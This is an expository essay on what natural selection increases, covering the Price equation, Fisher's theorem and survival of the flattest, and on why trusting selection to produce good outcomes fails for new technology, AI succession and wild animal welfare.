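# Trusting natural selection to produce good outcomes, and why the argument fails for technological risk

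## How natural selection works and what it increases

Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits that lead to more offspring or copies become more common. Charles Darwin described it in *On the Origin of Species* (1859), and biologists use it to explain why organisms fit their surroundings as well as they do. Over billions of years it has helped to produce complex bodies, intelligence and cooperation. Some people conclude from this record that people can trust selection to keep producing good results, in culture and technology as well as in nature. This optimistic argument now also appears in debates about artificial intelligence. Whether it holds depends first on what selection increases, which population genetics defines fairly exactly and more narrowly than the phrase "survival of the fittest" suggests.

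### Three conditions

The most cited statement of the conditions for natural selection comes from the geneticist Lewontin's *The Units of Selection* (1970). A population changes while three conditions hold: individuals differ from one another (variation), some variants survive and reproduce at higher rates than others (differential fitness), and offspring resemble their parents in the relevant respect (heredity).

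Anything that varies, reproduces and inherits can evolve by natural selection. The inheritance can be cultural rather than genetic, and resources don't have to be scarce. Lewontin pointed out that selection occurs between two bacterial strains growing in more broth than they can use, provided one divides faster. He applied the same conditions to everything from molecules before the origin of life to whole ecosystems. In one very simple example he used, Spiegelman and colleagues had put RNA in a test tube with its chemical building blocks and an enzyme that copies it. Copying errors produced variants, and those that copied faster took over the mixture. When the experimenters added a chemical that slows copying, one variant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1.

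Lewontin's 1970 wording of his third condition required fitness itself to be heritable. The philosopher Godfrey-Smith showed in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007) that this is too strong, because only the trait has to be heritable. If tall individuals have more children than short ones, and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller even if height makes no difference to anyone's reproduction from then on.

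Heredity is also the condition people most easily forget. If a disease kills one type more often than another, the mix of types changes, but Godfrey-Smith counts such culling as only a part of evolution by natural selection, since nobody has yet reproduced. The AI-risk writer Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, made the same point with stars. Stars that burn out quickly are less likely to be in the sky tonight, so the visible ones are a selected sample. But a long-lived star does not pass its longevity on to new stars, and nobody expects stars to develop organs for burning longer. (Complex adaptations need more than the three conditions, above all faithful copying over very many generations.)

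### Relative and absolute fitness

In this literature, fitness means the expected number of offspring or copies, not strength, health or quality of life. A measure of fitness also has to account for how quickly individuals reproduce. In one of Godfrey-Smith's cases, every individual splits into exactly two, but type A takes one day to split and type B takes two. Each day, A doubles while B grows by a factor of about 1.41, so A takes over even though every individual produces the same number of offspring.

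Absolute fitness is the number of offspring an organism leaves, and relative fitness is that number divided by the population average. Absolute fitness determines whether a population grows or shrinks, while relative fitness determines which traits spread within it. A trait can greatly increase absolute fitness without increasing relative fitness at all. Yudkowsky imagines a "Frodo gene" whose carrier saves the entire species from extinction. The gene does not become more common as a result, because the rescue helps carriers and non-carriers equally.

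### The Price equation

George Price, who worked at University College London, found a formula in the early 1970s that makes all this exact. Let $w$ be an individual's number of offspring, $\bar w$ the population average, and $z$ the individual's value for some trait. Let $\Delta z$ be the difference between the average trait value of that individual's offspring and its own value. The change in the population's average trait from one generation to the next is then

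$$\Delta \bar z = \mathrm{Cov}\!\left(\frac{w}{\bar w},\, z\right) + \mathrm{E}\!\left(\frac{w}{\bar w}\,\Delta z\right).$$

In the Price equation, the change in a trait's average equals the covariance of the trait with relative fitness, plus the average difference between offspring and parents, with parents weighted by how many offspring they leave. The first term is selection, and the second is imperfect inheritance. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, stresses that the second term also includes every force the first leaves out, such as lightning strikes and new food sources.

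For example, half of a population of 100 carries a trait ($z=1$) and half does not ($z=0$). Carriers leave 3 offspring each and the others leave 2, so the average is 2.5 and the relative fitnesses are 1.2 and 0.8. Covariance is the average product of two variables' deviations from their means. Carriers are 0.2 above the mean in relative fitness and 0.5 above it in the trait, and non-carriers are below by the same amounts, so the product is 0.1 for both groups and the covariance is 0.1. If offspring always match their parents, the trait's share should therefore rise from 0.5 to 0.6. Counting the offspring gives the same result, since 150 of the 250 are carriers.

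The trait spreads less if some of its carriers' offspring don't inherit it. If one in ten doesn't, the second term is −0.06 and the share rises only to 0.54. If one in six doesn't, the second term is −0.1 and the share doesn't change, even though carriers still leave 50% more offspring than everyone else.

The same example shows that a trait can spread in the same way whether the population is growing or dying out. If the offspring numbers are 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 3 and 2, the relative fitnesses are still 1.2 and 0.8, the covariance is still 0.1, and the trait still rises to 0.6. But the population now halves in one generation and keeps shrinking toward extinction, which the formula does not show.

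Biologists disagree about how useful the Price equation is. Martin Nowak, Roger Highfield and Matthijs van Veelen have called it a mathematical tautology, like saying that a football team wins by scoring one more goal than its opponent. Frank had also used the word, but he rejects the criticism because much of mathematics consists of writing the same thing in a more revealing form. Both sides agree that the equation is an identity and can't be used to predict anything without the fitnesses and the rules of inheritance. Any claim about evolution's long-run direction therefore needs assumptions beyond the equation itself.

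### Fisher's theorem

The best-known attempt to find a direction in natural selection dates from 1930, when the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published what he named the fundamental theorem of natural selection. He compared it to the second law of thermodynamics and said it held "the supreme position among the biological sciences". If the idea that selection improves things has a mathematical source, it is this theorem.

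The theorem follows from the Price equation in one step. Fitness is itself a trait, so put $w$ in place of $z$. The covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance, which gives

$$\Delta \bar w = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(w)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta w)}{\bar w}.$$

Then drop the second term, by assuming that offspring have exactly the fitness their parents had. What remains is the theorem in its simple form: mean fitness rises by the variance in fitness divided by its mean. A variance is never negative, so mean fitness can never fall. In the example above the variance is 0.25 and the mean 2.5, so mean fitness should rise by 0.1, and it does: with 60 per cent carriers the average is 2.6. (Fisher's own version runs in continuous time and counts only the additive genetic variance, roughly the part that genes contribute independently of one another.)

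Selection uses up the variation it works on. With constant fitness values, it ends when the fittest type has taken over and the variance in fitness is zero (lecture notes *Population Genetics and Evolution*, 2018). That type is the fittest the population already contained, which need not be the fittest possible.

The larger problem is the dropped term, which includes the effect of mutation. In reviewing the biological case, Harris (2026) notes in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* that most mutations lower fitness. Selection raises average fitness, mutation lowers it, and the population settles where the two balance. Average fitness is guaranteed to rise only when mutation is very rare.

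Fitness values also change. The climate shifts, predators and parasites evolve, and a trait can alter fitness values as it spreads. Suppose that in the example carriers do well by grabbing food in a way that wastes some of it. Once they make up 60 per cent of the population, there is less food for everybody, and carriers leave 2.5 offspring while the others leave 1.5. The trait is still spreading, but mean fitness has fallen from 2.5 to 2.1. Selection raised it by 0.1, as Fisher's theorem requires, and the worse conditions lowered it by 0.5.

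Biologists call this frequency dependence: a type's fitness depends on how common it and the other types are. This is normal in nature. The textbook treatment in *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* concludes that under frequency dependence a population generally does not evolve towards a fitness maximum, so Fisher's theorem is not valid there. Price (1972), in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, interpreted the theorem differently, and most specialists have since adopted his reading. He argued that Fisher meant only the part of the change in mean fitness due to natural selection, and assigned everything else, including the effects of a changing mix of genes, to the "environment". On that reading the theorem is correct and very general, but it no longer shows that fitness improves overall. Price judged that mean fitness is "about as likely to decrease under natural selection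 as to increase".

Fisher knew this. He measured fitness as a growth rate, births minus deaths, on which zero means a population that holds steady. That rate has to stay near zero in the long run, or the species would die out or overrun the earth. Ten pages after the theorem he wrote down a fuller balance,

$$\frac{dM}{dt} = W - D - \frac{M}{C},$$

where $M$ is mean fitness, $W$ the gain from selection, $D$ the deterioration of the environment, and $M/C$ a correction for crowding, with $C$ a constant. Grafen (2020), in *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, revived this neglected formula and defends the theorem as the natural way to isolate selection's contribution. Other mathematical geneticists grant the algebra and doubt that the isolated part means much biologically. The quarrel matters less here than the common ground. Nobody in it holds that mean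 fitness must go up.

### Survival of the flattest

Even in a constant environment, selection can also fail to favor the fastest-replicating genotype if copying is error-prone. In a fitness landscape, each possible genotype has a location, and the height of the ground is its rate of replication. One peak might be high and narrow, so that almost any mutation sharply reduces the offspring's replication rate. Another might be lower and broad, so that mutants replicate nearly as fast as their parents. If the type on the high peak makes 3 copies, half of them free of crippling mutations, and the type on the low peak makes 2, with 90% free of them, the averages are 1.5 and 1.8 working copies. The slower type therefore wins, though it would lose if copying were accurate.

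Wilke and colleagues (2001), in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates*, named the effect "survival of the flattest" after seeing it in self-copying computer programs. They evolved 40 pairs of populations, with one of each pair under a fourfold higher mutation rate. In 12 pairs, the dominant type in the low-mutation population replicated more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. When these 12 pairs competed at a range of mutation rates, the slower replicator won in every pair once the rate was high enough.

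Selection can also favour robustness to mutation over fast replication in viruses. In *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses*, Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues (2007) compared two populations of a virus. One contained the fastest replicators along with a long tail of slow ones, while the other, more robust population clustered around middling rates. They estimated that harmful mutations had, on average, about seven times as large an effect on the first population. The fast population won in ordinary competition. Its lead shrank as they added a mutagen (a chemical that causes mutations), and above roughly 30 micrograms per millilitre the robust population won. A second mutagen shifted the competition in the same direction.

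How far this result conflicts with "survival of the fittest" depends partly on how fitness is defined. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest, and natural selection* (Tejero, Marín and Montero, 2011) defines a type's effective fitness as its replication rate multiplied by its chance of being copied correctly. By that measure, the flat type is fitter at high mutation rates, so selection still favors the fitter type. This seems right, and it fits the definition of fitness as expected copies if only working copies count. But it doesn't support the expectation that selection will find the highest-performing design, because the design that copied itself fastest competed with the flat type and lost.

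### Adaptation and progress

Selection can still be strong. *Realization of ongoing evolutionary adaptation in the field* (2026) lists wild populations that evolved tolerance of toxic metals, drought, new predators or herbicides within 5 to 20 generations. It also says that the rate at which mean fitness changes in natural populations, which is a different quantity, remains unclear. Adaptation is a better fit to the conditions a population faces, whereas progress is improvement by some standard that stays fixed while conditions change. Showing that adaptation leads to progress takes a separate argument.

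Price wrote that selection acts to fit a species to "the conditions that existed an instant earlier". Queller (2017), in *Fundamental Theorems of Evolution*, compares this to generals who always fight the last war. For instance, when females are in excess, mothers who bear more sons gain grandchildren, but the extra sons then face more rivals and the gain shrinks. Queller means the comparison partly as a defence, since generals who study the last war do end up with better weapons. That defence is fair when new conditions resemble the old ones, but if conditions keep changing, the population lags behind them. In Grafen's model, in which the best value of a trait drifts steadily, the population follows at a constant distance proportional to the speed of the drift.

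In the test-tube experiment, the resistant RNA variant copied itself twice as fast as the original when the inhibitor was present. Without the inhibitor, according to Lewontin's account, both doubled every 1.0 minute, so the variant had no advantage.

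## The argument for trusting natural selection

Few people who trust evolution rely on Fisher's theorem. They point to the record. The standard statement of their position comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, who named it the Panglossian view, after the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who believes that everything is for the best. Life began as simple replicators without minds and went on to produce consciousness, language and reason. Then culture and technology sped things up, and over the past few centuries people gained longer lives, more knowledge and far more productive work. A Panglossian takes this success as good grounds for expecting that evolution, "whether biological, memetic, or technological", will keep leading somewhere desirable. (Memetic evolution is the spread of ideas and habits by copying.)

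Bostrom states the view in order to reject it, but he states it fairly. It has four premises:

1. The record so far is good.
2. Selection produced that record, and luck did not.
3. Selection will go on having the same kind of effect.
4. Selection works in culture and technology much as it does in nature.

If all four are true, people can leave nature, culture and technology to selection and expect good results.

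Premise 1 could mean that things have improved, or that they are good overall. In *Techno-Optimism*, the philosopher John Danaher argues that only the second belief counts as optimism. If life were miserable and everyone then got one extra ice cream a week, things would have improved, but people would have little reason to celebrate. The gains in human life that Bostrom lists are improvements, nearly all of them for one species in the last few hundred years.

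Bostrom attacks premises 2 and 3. Much of the progress may have been luck, and the record can't easily settle whether it was, because there are observers only where things went well. Even if the rise of intelligent life was nearly inevitable, it wouldn't follow that the good trend will continue. A disaster could end it suddenly. Less obviously, evolution could go on producing more complex and capable things while conscious beings become rare or vanish. Bostrom sees no strong reason either to expect this second outcome or to rule it out, so he recommends being agnostic.

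An optimist can argue that a long good record makes a good future likely rather than certain, and can look for something that would sustain the trend, such as selection for patient agents who plan far ahead. An optimist can also argue that selection makes mistakes but planners make worse ones, as the economist Friedrich Hayek did about markets and inherited rules. Proponents of the argument differ mainly in how they support premise 3.

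### Spencer's proof and Huxley's reply

In *Social Statics* (1851), the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer argued that progress is "not an accident, but a necessity". He granted that expecting progress because there has been progress is only a "plausible speculation", so he offered a proof. He argued that all evil is a lack of fit between a living thing and its conditions, in which some faculty is stronger or weaker than the conditions require. Because faculties grow with use and shrink with disuse, every excess and shortfall must eventually disappear, and all evil with them. In his view, people still rob and fight because they keep the traits that suited an earlier, predatory life, and living in society will gradually remove these traits.

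Spencer was writing eight years before the *Origin*, and he relied on the inheritance of traits acquired through use, not on natural selection. Work thickens a blacksmith's arm, for example, and his descendants inherit the change. Spencer believed that greyhounds in the high Andes had grown better lungs over the generations in this way. He later coined the phrase "survival of the fittest". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Herbert Spencer* adds that he thought progress was necessary only overall and that no purpose steered it.

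The proof gets its certainty from its first step, which defines evil as misfit. But adaptation can be harmful, as Spencer's own examples show. He counts the drunkard and the opium eater as adapted because their bodies become resistant to the drug and they need ever larger doses. He also assumes that the human race continues and "the constitution of things remains the same", which rules out extinction and changing conditions, the two most obvious ways for the trend to fail.

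The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, in *Evolution and Ethics* (1894), blamed much of the confusion on Spencer's phrase "survival of the fittest", because "fittest" sounds like "best". Which organisms are fittest depends on the conditions. If the northern hemisphere cooled again, the fittest plants might be lichens and the microscopic organisms that colour snow red. Huxley had already complained about the phrase in an 1890 letter, quoted in Clark University's *Jungle versus Garden*. He wrote that selection "may work towards degradation", as in epizoa, parasites that live on the outside of other animals.

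Huxley accepted that the struggle for existence had done admirable work in nature, but he rejected premise 4. He thought social progress consists in checking that struggle at every step, through laws and morals that help as many people as possible to survive. He and Spencer also disagreed about politics. Spencer wanted the state to protect individual rights and do nothing else, which ruled out public schools and public care for the sick. Huxley attacked the "fanatical individualism" that took nature as a model for society.

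The Spectator, a London weekly, had objected to Huxley's argument in May 1893. It argued that moral laws are as much a product of evolution as the falcon's beak, so people who follow them are modifying the process and not combating it. This is probably right about where morality came from, and Huxley agreed that moral feelings evolved. But he noted that immoral feelings evolved too, and that the thief follows nature as much as the philanthropist. The objection also weakens the optimist's case, because if laws and public hospitals count as evolution, "trust evolution" is no reason to oppose them.

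### Complexity and direction

Biologists abandoned Spencer's mechanism long ago, but the idea of a built-in direction has had better defenders. Bostrom cites the journalist Robert Wright's *Nonzero* for the claim that both the history of life and human history tend toward greater complexity, and the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould for the opposite claim.

Wright's mechanism is the non-zero-sum game, an interaction from which both sides can gain. Genes that cooperate in a cell, cells in a body and villagers in a state can do things they couldn't do alone, and they tend to displace those that act alone. Inventions such as writing and money then let more people play such games over greater distances. This is one of the strongest versions of the optimistic argument because a single mechanism supports premises 2, 3 and 4.

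Gould thought the trend needed no mechanism. In *Full House* (1996) he compared it to a drunkard staggering along a pavement between a wall and a gutter. Each step is as likely to go left as right, but the wall stops him on one side, so he eventually falls into the gutter. Life started about as simple as it can be. If lineages then change at random, some will become more complex, and the most complex organism alive will be more complex as time passes, even if no lineage tends toward complexity. Most organisms are still bacteria. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), Gould argued that if the history of life were replayed from an early point, nothing like humans would be likely to appear.

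Wright answers that lineages don't just change at random. Predators and prey, for instance, push each other toward better senses and brains. That seems right for some lineages, though many parasites have evolved simpler senses and brains. Wright also made the large concession that what he called destiny might not happen, just as a poppy seed's destiny is to become a poppy but some seeds are eaten instead.

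Complexity is different from goodness, whoever is right about complexity. Wright himself gives war a large part in his account, because a common enemy is one of the things that push people into larger groups.

### Selection among firms

Economists worked out premise 4 in more detail than most. In 1950 Armen Alchian asked how far economics could get without assuming that business people know what they are doing. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where people will still be driving later, although none of them planned it. Alchian argued that markets act on firms in a similar way. Those that make a profit stay in business, and others copy them. But he also pointed out that a firm needs only positive profits to survive, not the highest possible, so the survivors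 may only be the best of a poor group.

Milton Friedman went further in 1953, arguing that economists can treat firms as if they maximised profit because firms that stray far from doing so won't last. Sidney Winter's main objection, in 1964, was that this argument lacked a counterpart to heredity. Selection can spread a way of doing business only if firms stick to it. Suppose 1,000 firms each make one big decision a year by tossing a coin, and each year the half that guess wrong go bankrupt. After five years about 31 firms remain, and each still has a one-half chance of surviving the sixth.

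Winter had other doubts. Profitable firms' methods will take over the market only if those firms expand, and some owners would rather spend the profits. A rule that did well at the old prices may also do badly at new ones, so a firm's survival doesn't show that it would maximise profit in conditions it has never faced.

Friedman's claim was about predicting what firms do. The optimistic argument also assumes that what is profitable is beneficial. This is often true when buyers know what they are getting and nobody else is harmed. It is false, for example, when a factory saves money by dumping its waste in a river.

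### Accelerationists and AI succession

Effective accelerationism, a movement that began online in 2022, applies the argument to technology as a whole. Its founders, among them the physicist Guillaume Verdon (writing as "Beff Jezos"), support premise 3 with thermodynamics. They hold that matter tends to organise itself into forms that capture and use more energy, and that life, markets and AI continue this tendency. In their view, people should trust the process and speed it up. The investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) likewise describes the market economy as an evolving, adaptive system.

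Even if the physics is right, it only concerns which arrangements will become common, as did Huxley's point about lichens. Danaher concludes that strong forms of techno-optimism in general are not defensible, because they require knowledge that nobody has. He thinks a modest form may be defensible, on which things can go well if people work to make them go well. That view does not support leaving the outcome to natural selection.

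The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), has a more careful argument. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "succession", the passing of power to AI or AI-augmented humans, is inevitable. He gave four reasons. No government or organisation can decide for humanity how the world should be run. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works. They won't stop at the human level. And over time the most intelligent things will gain resources and power.

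The last step is a selection argument, but nothing in it ensures a good outcome, and Sutton said that outcomes could be good or bad. In his February talk *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) again presented AI as the inevitable next step in the development of the universe. He said people should therefore embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure", and that they should prefer decentralised cooperation to central control.

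Patel agreed with all four steps and still wasn't reassured. He worried about so much power going so quickly to entities that nobody fully understands. Sutton answered that most people have little influence on the future anyway, and that humanity's record isn't very good. Both may be true, but neither is a reason to expect AI to do better. Patel replied that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both changes, and that he would want to know which kind he was accepting. Sutton agreed that people should try to make the future good, but warned them against feeling entitled to the future they want.

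Sutton also makes premise 4 harder to defend. He thinks the world is moving from an age of replication to an age of design, in which AIs will design other AIs and may not copy themselves at all. In that case heredity, one of Lewontin's three conditions, might be missing, and billions of years of biology would be poor evidence about what comes next. Bostrom sees the fact that nobody is in charge as the problem. He argues that if competition would by default eliminate what people value, the only escape is a single authority at the highest level that can control the course of evolution.

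### Trusting what selection has already tested

Respect for evolution can also lead to the opposite advice. A human liver is the product of hundreds of millions of years of selection and a new drug is not, so someone who understands neither well should be slow to interfere with the liver. Someone who follows this advice trusts what selection has already produced, while a Panglossian trusts selection to deal with whatever comes next.

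The difference between trusting selection and trusting what has survived it hardly matters for old things in old conditions, but it matters a great deal for new technology. The Panglossian advice is to let a new technology spread so that competition can sort the good uses from the bad, while the cautious advice is to hold it back until somebody can explain why it should do better than what it replaces. People easily slide from one position to the other because both rely on the same billions of years of evolution, but evidence for the cautious position is often evidence against the Panglossian one. If eyes and immune systems deserve trust because they have survived so much testing, an untested invention doesn't deserve it yet.

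The most developed version of the cautious argument concerns medicine. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) proposed a test for enhancements, meaning treatments that make some part of the body work better than its normal healthy range. In *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) phrased the test as a question: if the change would be beneficial, why have we not already evolved to be that way? Doctors often fail even to repair the body, despite having data from large trials, so anyone who hopes to improve on its normal function should be able to answer this question. Three kinds of answer are acceptable.

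**Altered tradeoffs.** Selection fitted the body to conditions that have since changed. Craving calories and storing fat were advantages for people who often went hungry, but where food is always available, the same appetite leads to obesity. A drug that reduces appetite therefore passes the test, because eating less would have been dangerous for a hunter-gatherer and usually isn't now. The 2021 chapter described progress on obesity as limited but expressed hope. That same year, the US regulator approved semaglutide for weight loss, a drug that works largely by reducing appetite.

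**Evolutionary incapacity.** The change would have raised fitness, but selection couldn't reach it. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria, and two copies cause a potentially fatal anaemia. It would be best if everyone had exactly one copy. Such a population can't last, because on average a quarter of the children of two carriers inherit two copies and another quarter inherit none. Let $s$ be the share of fitness that people with no copy lose to malaria, and $t$ the share that people with two copies lose to anaemia. By a standard result in population genetics, selection stops changing the gene's frequency $q$ when

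$$q = \frac{s}{s+t}.$$

Suppose that malaria reduces the fitness of people with no copies by 10 per cent ($s=0.1$) and that everyone with two copies dies before having children ($t=1$). Then $q$ is 1/11. About 17 per cent of babies have one copy and are better protected against malaria, 0.8 per cent have two copies and die young, and average fitness is 9 per cent below that of people with one copy. Selection keeps the population at this equilibrium, although genetic screening before birth, or a drug that imitates the effect of a single copy, could do better.

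Natural selection can also be incapable of spreading a beneficial gene in the time available. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a gene with an advantage of 0.1 per cent, which needs 9,200 generations, or more than 200,000 years in humans, to spread from 0.01 per cent of the population to half of it.

**Value discordance** explains why humans haven't evolved some changes that would be good for them but bad for their fitness. Contraceptives are the clearest case, since it is easy to see why humans never evolved a way to switch off their fertility. To use this explanation, one has to identify the loss in fitness and be willing to accept it. If a memory drug seems to have no drawbacks, selection may have worked against better memory because of a side effect that doctors haven't noticed yet. Mice that geneticists engineered to have better memories also turned out to be more sensitive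 to pain.

When nobody can give an answer, the advice is to be careful, though good evidence from trials or long use can outweigh that advice. This applies to stimulants that let people sleep less, because sleep does more than save energy and its other functions are poorly understood. A good answer removes one reason to suspect that a treatment is unsafe, but the ordinary reasons remain.

The bioethicists Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan criticised the approach in 2011 for assuming that evolution makes organisms optimal. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the approach is meant to find where evolution doesn't do this, and that overrating evolution merely produces too many false alarms. This defence works within medicine, but the test is of little use for inventions that have no counterpart in nature. Selection could never have made a silicon chip, so a chip passes the test immediately, but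 passing is no evidence of what the chip will do.

### Local tinkering and global change

In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about risk, and his co-authors made a broader case for caution, focused on how far a mistake can spread. A mutation starts in one organism in one place. If it is harmful, it usually dies out there, and oceans, mountains and deserts contain many of the larger disturbances. Natural changes therefore amount to an enormous number of small experiments whose effects mostly average out across the planet.

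The variations have thin tails, like human body weight, where no single person can make much difference to the total. Wealth has fat tails, because one person can own more than the poorest two billion. The authors argue that engineers who introduce the same design all over the world at once turn many separate small risks into one large risk with fat tails. They admit that nature also causes global disasters, such as mass extinctions, but at intervals of millions of years. They would forbid any action whose worst case is irreversible ruin until its safety is nearly certain, whatever its benefits.

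On these grounds, Taleb and his co-authors want severe limits on genetically modified crops. In 2014 such crops made up almost 90 per cent of the corn and 94 per cent of the soybeans in the United States. They can also cross with wild plants, after which nobody can remove the new genes. Defenders of the crops say that farmers have modified plants by selective breeding for generations. Taleb and his co-authors answer that breeding was slow enough for harmful variants to die out locally, and that putting a fish gene into a tomato skips this stage. They respond to the argument that modified crops could prevent famine by blaming hunger on bad policy and comparing the proposal to playing Russian roulette to get out of poverty.

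That comparison works only if the gun is loaded, which the defenders deny. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the evidence in 2016 and found no sign that food from these crops was riskier to eat than food from conventionally bred ones. Taleb's side can reply that a clean record is weak evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe.

Other criticisms concern the contrast between breeding and engineering. For much of the last century, plant breeders used radiation and chemicals to produce random mutations, and many of the resulting varieties reached farms without a long history of selection. Gene transfer between distant species isn't new either, since researchers reported in 2015 that cultivated sweet potatoes contain working genes from a soil bacterium. *The Precautionary Principle* argues that natural transfers of this kind are the rare survivors of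 long competition. That is a fair answer for the sweet potato, but it doesn't apply to crops bred with radiation or chemicals.

The best evidence for the authors' worry comes from a crop that nobody had genetically engineered. By 1970, about 85 per cent of American corn shared a trait for male sterility, which seed companies liked because it made hybrid seed cheaper to produce. The trait also made the plants vulnerable to one strain of a leaf fungus, and the country lost roughly 15 per cent of that year's harvest. The trait became dangerous because conventional breeders had put it in so much of the crop. The authors' view of nuclear power fits this explanation better than it fits a warning against engineering itself. Reactors are not a product of evolution, yet the authors would judge small amounts of nuclear power by ordinary costs and benefits, because they expect the harm from an accident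 to stay local.

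## Why fitness is not welfare

Selection reliably spreads whatever copies itself best. The optimistic argument also assumes that what copies itself best is good for somebody. Some people assume this because they treat success in selection as a kind of merit. Others predict that fitness will stay correlated with welfare, meaning how well things go for beings whose lives matter.

### From "is" to "ought"

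Treating success as merit is a mistake in reasoning, whatever the facts about evolution. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), the philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morals pass from how things are to how they ought to be without noticing. He wrote that "ought" expresses "some new relation", so anyone who introduces it has to give a reason. For example, even if selection favoured jealousy, that would not show whether jealousy is good without a further premise about what is good.

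The philosopher G. E. Moore made a related criticism of Spencer in *Naturalistic Ethics*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). Spencer had argued at length that some kinds of conduct are more evolved than others, and then announced that he had shown them to be morally better. Moore thought that Spencer was at least under the influence of what he called the naturalistic fallacy, the mistake of identifying goodness with a natural property such as being pleasant or being more evolved. If "good" simply meant "more evolved", it would be as pointless to ask whether highly evolved conduct is good as to ask whether a bachelor is unmarried. (People now often use Moore's phrase for Hume's point too, and PhilPapers' *The Naturalistic Fallacy* lists both meanings.)

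Philosophers still disagree about Moore's test. *Open question argument* (McPherson 2015) describes a century of objections, along with attempts to save the core of the argument. One objection is that people could also sensibly ask whether water is H₂O, even though it is.

That dispute matters little here, because an optimist doesn't have to define goodness. Moore saw no fallacy in believing that more evolved things happen to be better. But someone who believes this must first decide what is good and then compare the products of evolution with that standard, and the theory of evolution doesn't help them choose that standard. Spencer did choose one, granting that conduct which produces more life is good only if life contains more pleasure than pain. Moore replied that this isn't enough if pleasure is what counts, since a small amount of intensely pleasant life could contain more pleasure than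 a vast amount of life that is barely worth living.

Bostrom points out that if a plague killed every mammal, the pathogen would have proved fitter than the mammals, but its victory would not be a good thing. An optimist can accept this and treat the plague as an exception, along with traits that spread within a population and then destroy it. But this assumes that fitness and welfare usually go together, which is an empirical claim that the optimist has to support with evidence.

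### Suffering in wild animals

Trusting natural selection to produce good outcomes has some basis in biology. The economist Ng (1995), in *Towards Welfare Biology*, describes pleasure and pain as rewards and penalties. Eating and mating feel good, injury and starvation hurt, and animals that respond accordingly leave more offspring. The philosophers Browning and Veit (2023), in *Positive Wild Animal Welfare*, also expect fitness and welfare to go together most of the time.

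To guide an animal's choices, feelings only need to differ in how pleasant they are. Ng asked why starving should hurt at all, when it would be enough for starving to be less pleasant than eating. An animal whose feelings run from agony to indifference could make the same choices as one whose feelings run from indifference to bliss. Selection for choices that improve fitness therefore doesn't determine whether an animal's life is pleasant overall.

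Ng found it hard to imagine that most wild animals' lives contain more enjoyment than suffering, because most offspring die before they can breed. An American lobster lays about 8,500 eggs at a time, and an eastern oyster at least half a million. If the population is stable, each mother leaves on average one daughter that lives to breed, and nearly all the other offspring starve or are eaten.

He also offered a proof. Let $E$ be the enjoyment of an animal that succeeds in reproducing, $S$ the suffering of one that fails, and $n$ the number of failures per success. Both feelings use up bodily resources, $C_E$ and $C_S$, with diminishing returns: each further unit of resources adds less feeling than the one before. Ng assumed that the same function relates cost to feeling in both cases. He also assumed that selection makes the contrast between success and failure as large as it can for a given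 total cost, $C_E + nC_S$. This happens when

$$nE'(C_E) = S'(C_S),$$

where $E'$ and $S'$ are the extra feeling from one more unit of resources. Suffering is expensive when failure is common, because the cost recurs with every failure, so selection favours milder suffering in each. Ng concluded that the milder suffering never makes up for the larger number of sufferers, and that total suffering, $nS$, always exceeds total enjoyment, $E$. He called this the Buddhist Premise.

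The proof contained an error, which Ng himself helped to correct 24 years later. Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, showed that diminishing returns are not enough to guarantee the result. The revised proof assumes that the square of the function also has diminishing returns, which is a stronger condition. Suppose, for instance, that feeling equals cost raised to some power $a$ between 0 and 1. Then

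$$E = n^{a/(1-a)}\,S.$$

If ten animals fail for each one that succeeds, the balance of enjoyment and suffering depends on $a$. When $a$ is 1/4, a success brings 2.2 times as much enjoyment as a failure brings suffering, so total suffering is 4.6 times total enjoyment. When $a$ is 1/2, the totals are equal. When $a$ is 3/4, a success brings 1,000 times as much enjoyment as a failure brings suffering, so total enjoyment is 100 times total suffering. Returns diminish in all three cases, and Groff and Ng know of no biological evidence that would decide between them. Under the logarithmic curve they find most plausible, the balance can also go either way, though it leans toward suffering in animals with more intense experiences.

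Groff warned in *How Much Do Wild Animals Suffer?* (2019) that the correction doesn't show that enjoyment predominates, and that both models are probably deeply flawed. Lukas Gloor gives several reasons for distrusting them in *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments* (2026). Hunger has to keep hurting as long as an animal needs food, so selection can't make it milder just because it is common. Most baby sea turtles die young, but those that survive may need their limbs for more than 50 years, and Gloor sees no reason why hatchlings should feel less pain than animals with better prospects. Selection also does little to reduce pain that comes after reproduction, such as arthritis in old animals. But it acts against permanent bliss, because a blissful animal would stop looking for food.

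Browning and Veit argue the other side. Predators usually kill their prey within minutes, and fear can dull pain. Rats exposed to cats, for example, become less sensitive to pain unless they receive a drug that blocks opioids. Browning and Veit also complain that writers who list the horrors of nature tend to leave out play, warmth, exploration and full stomachs.

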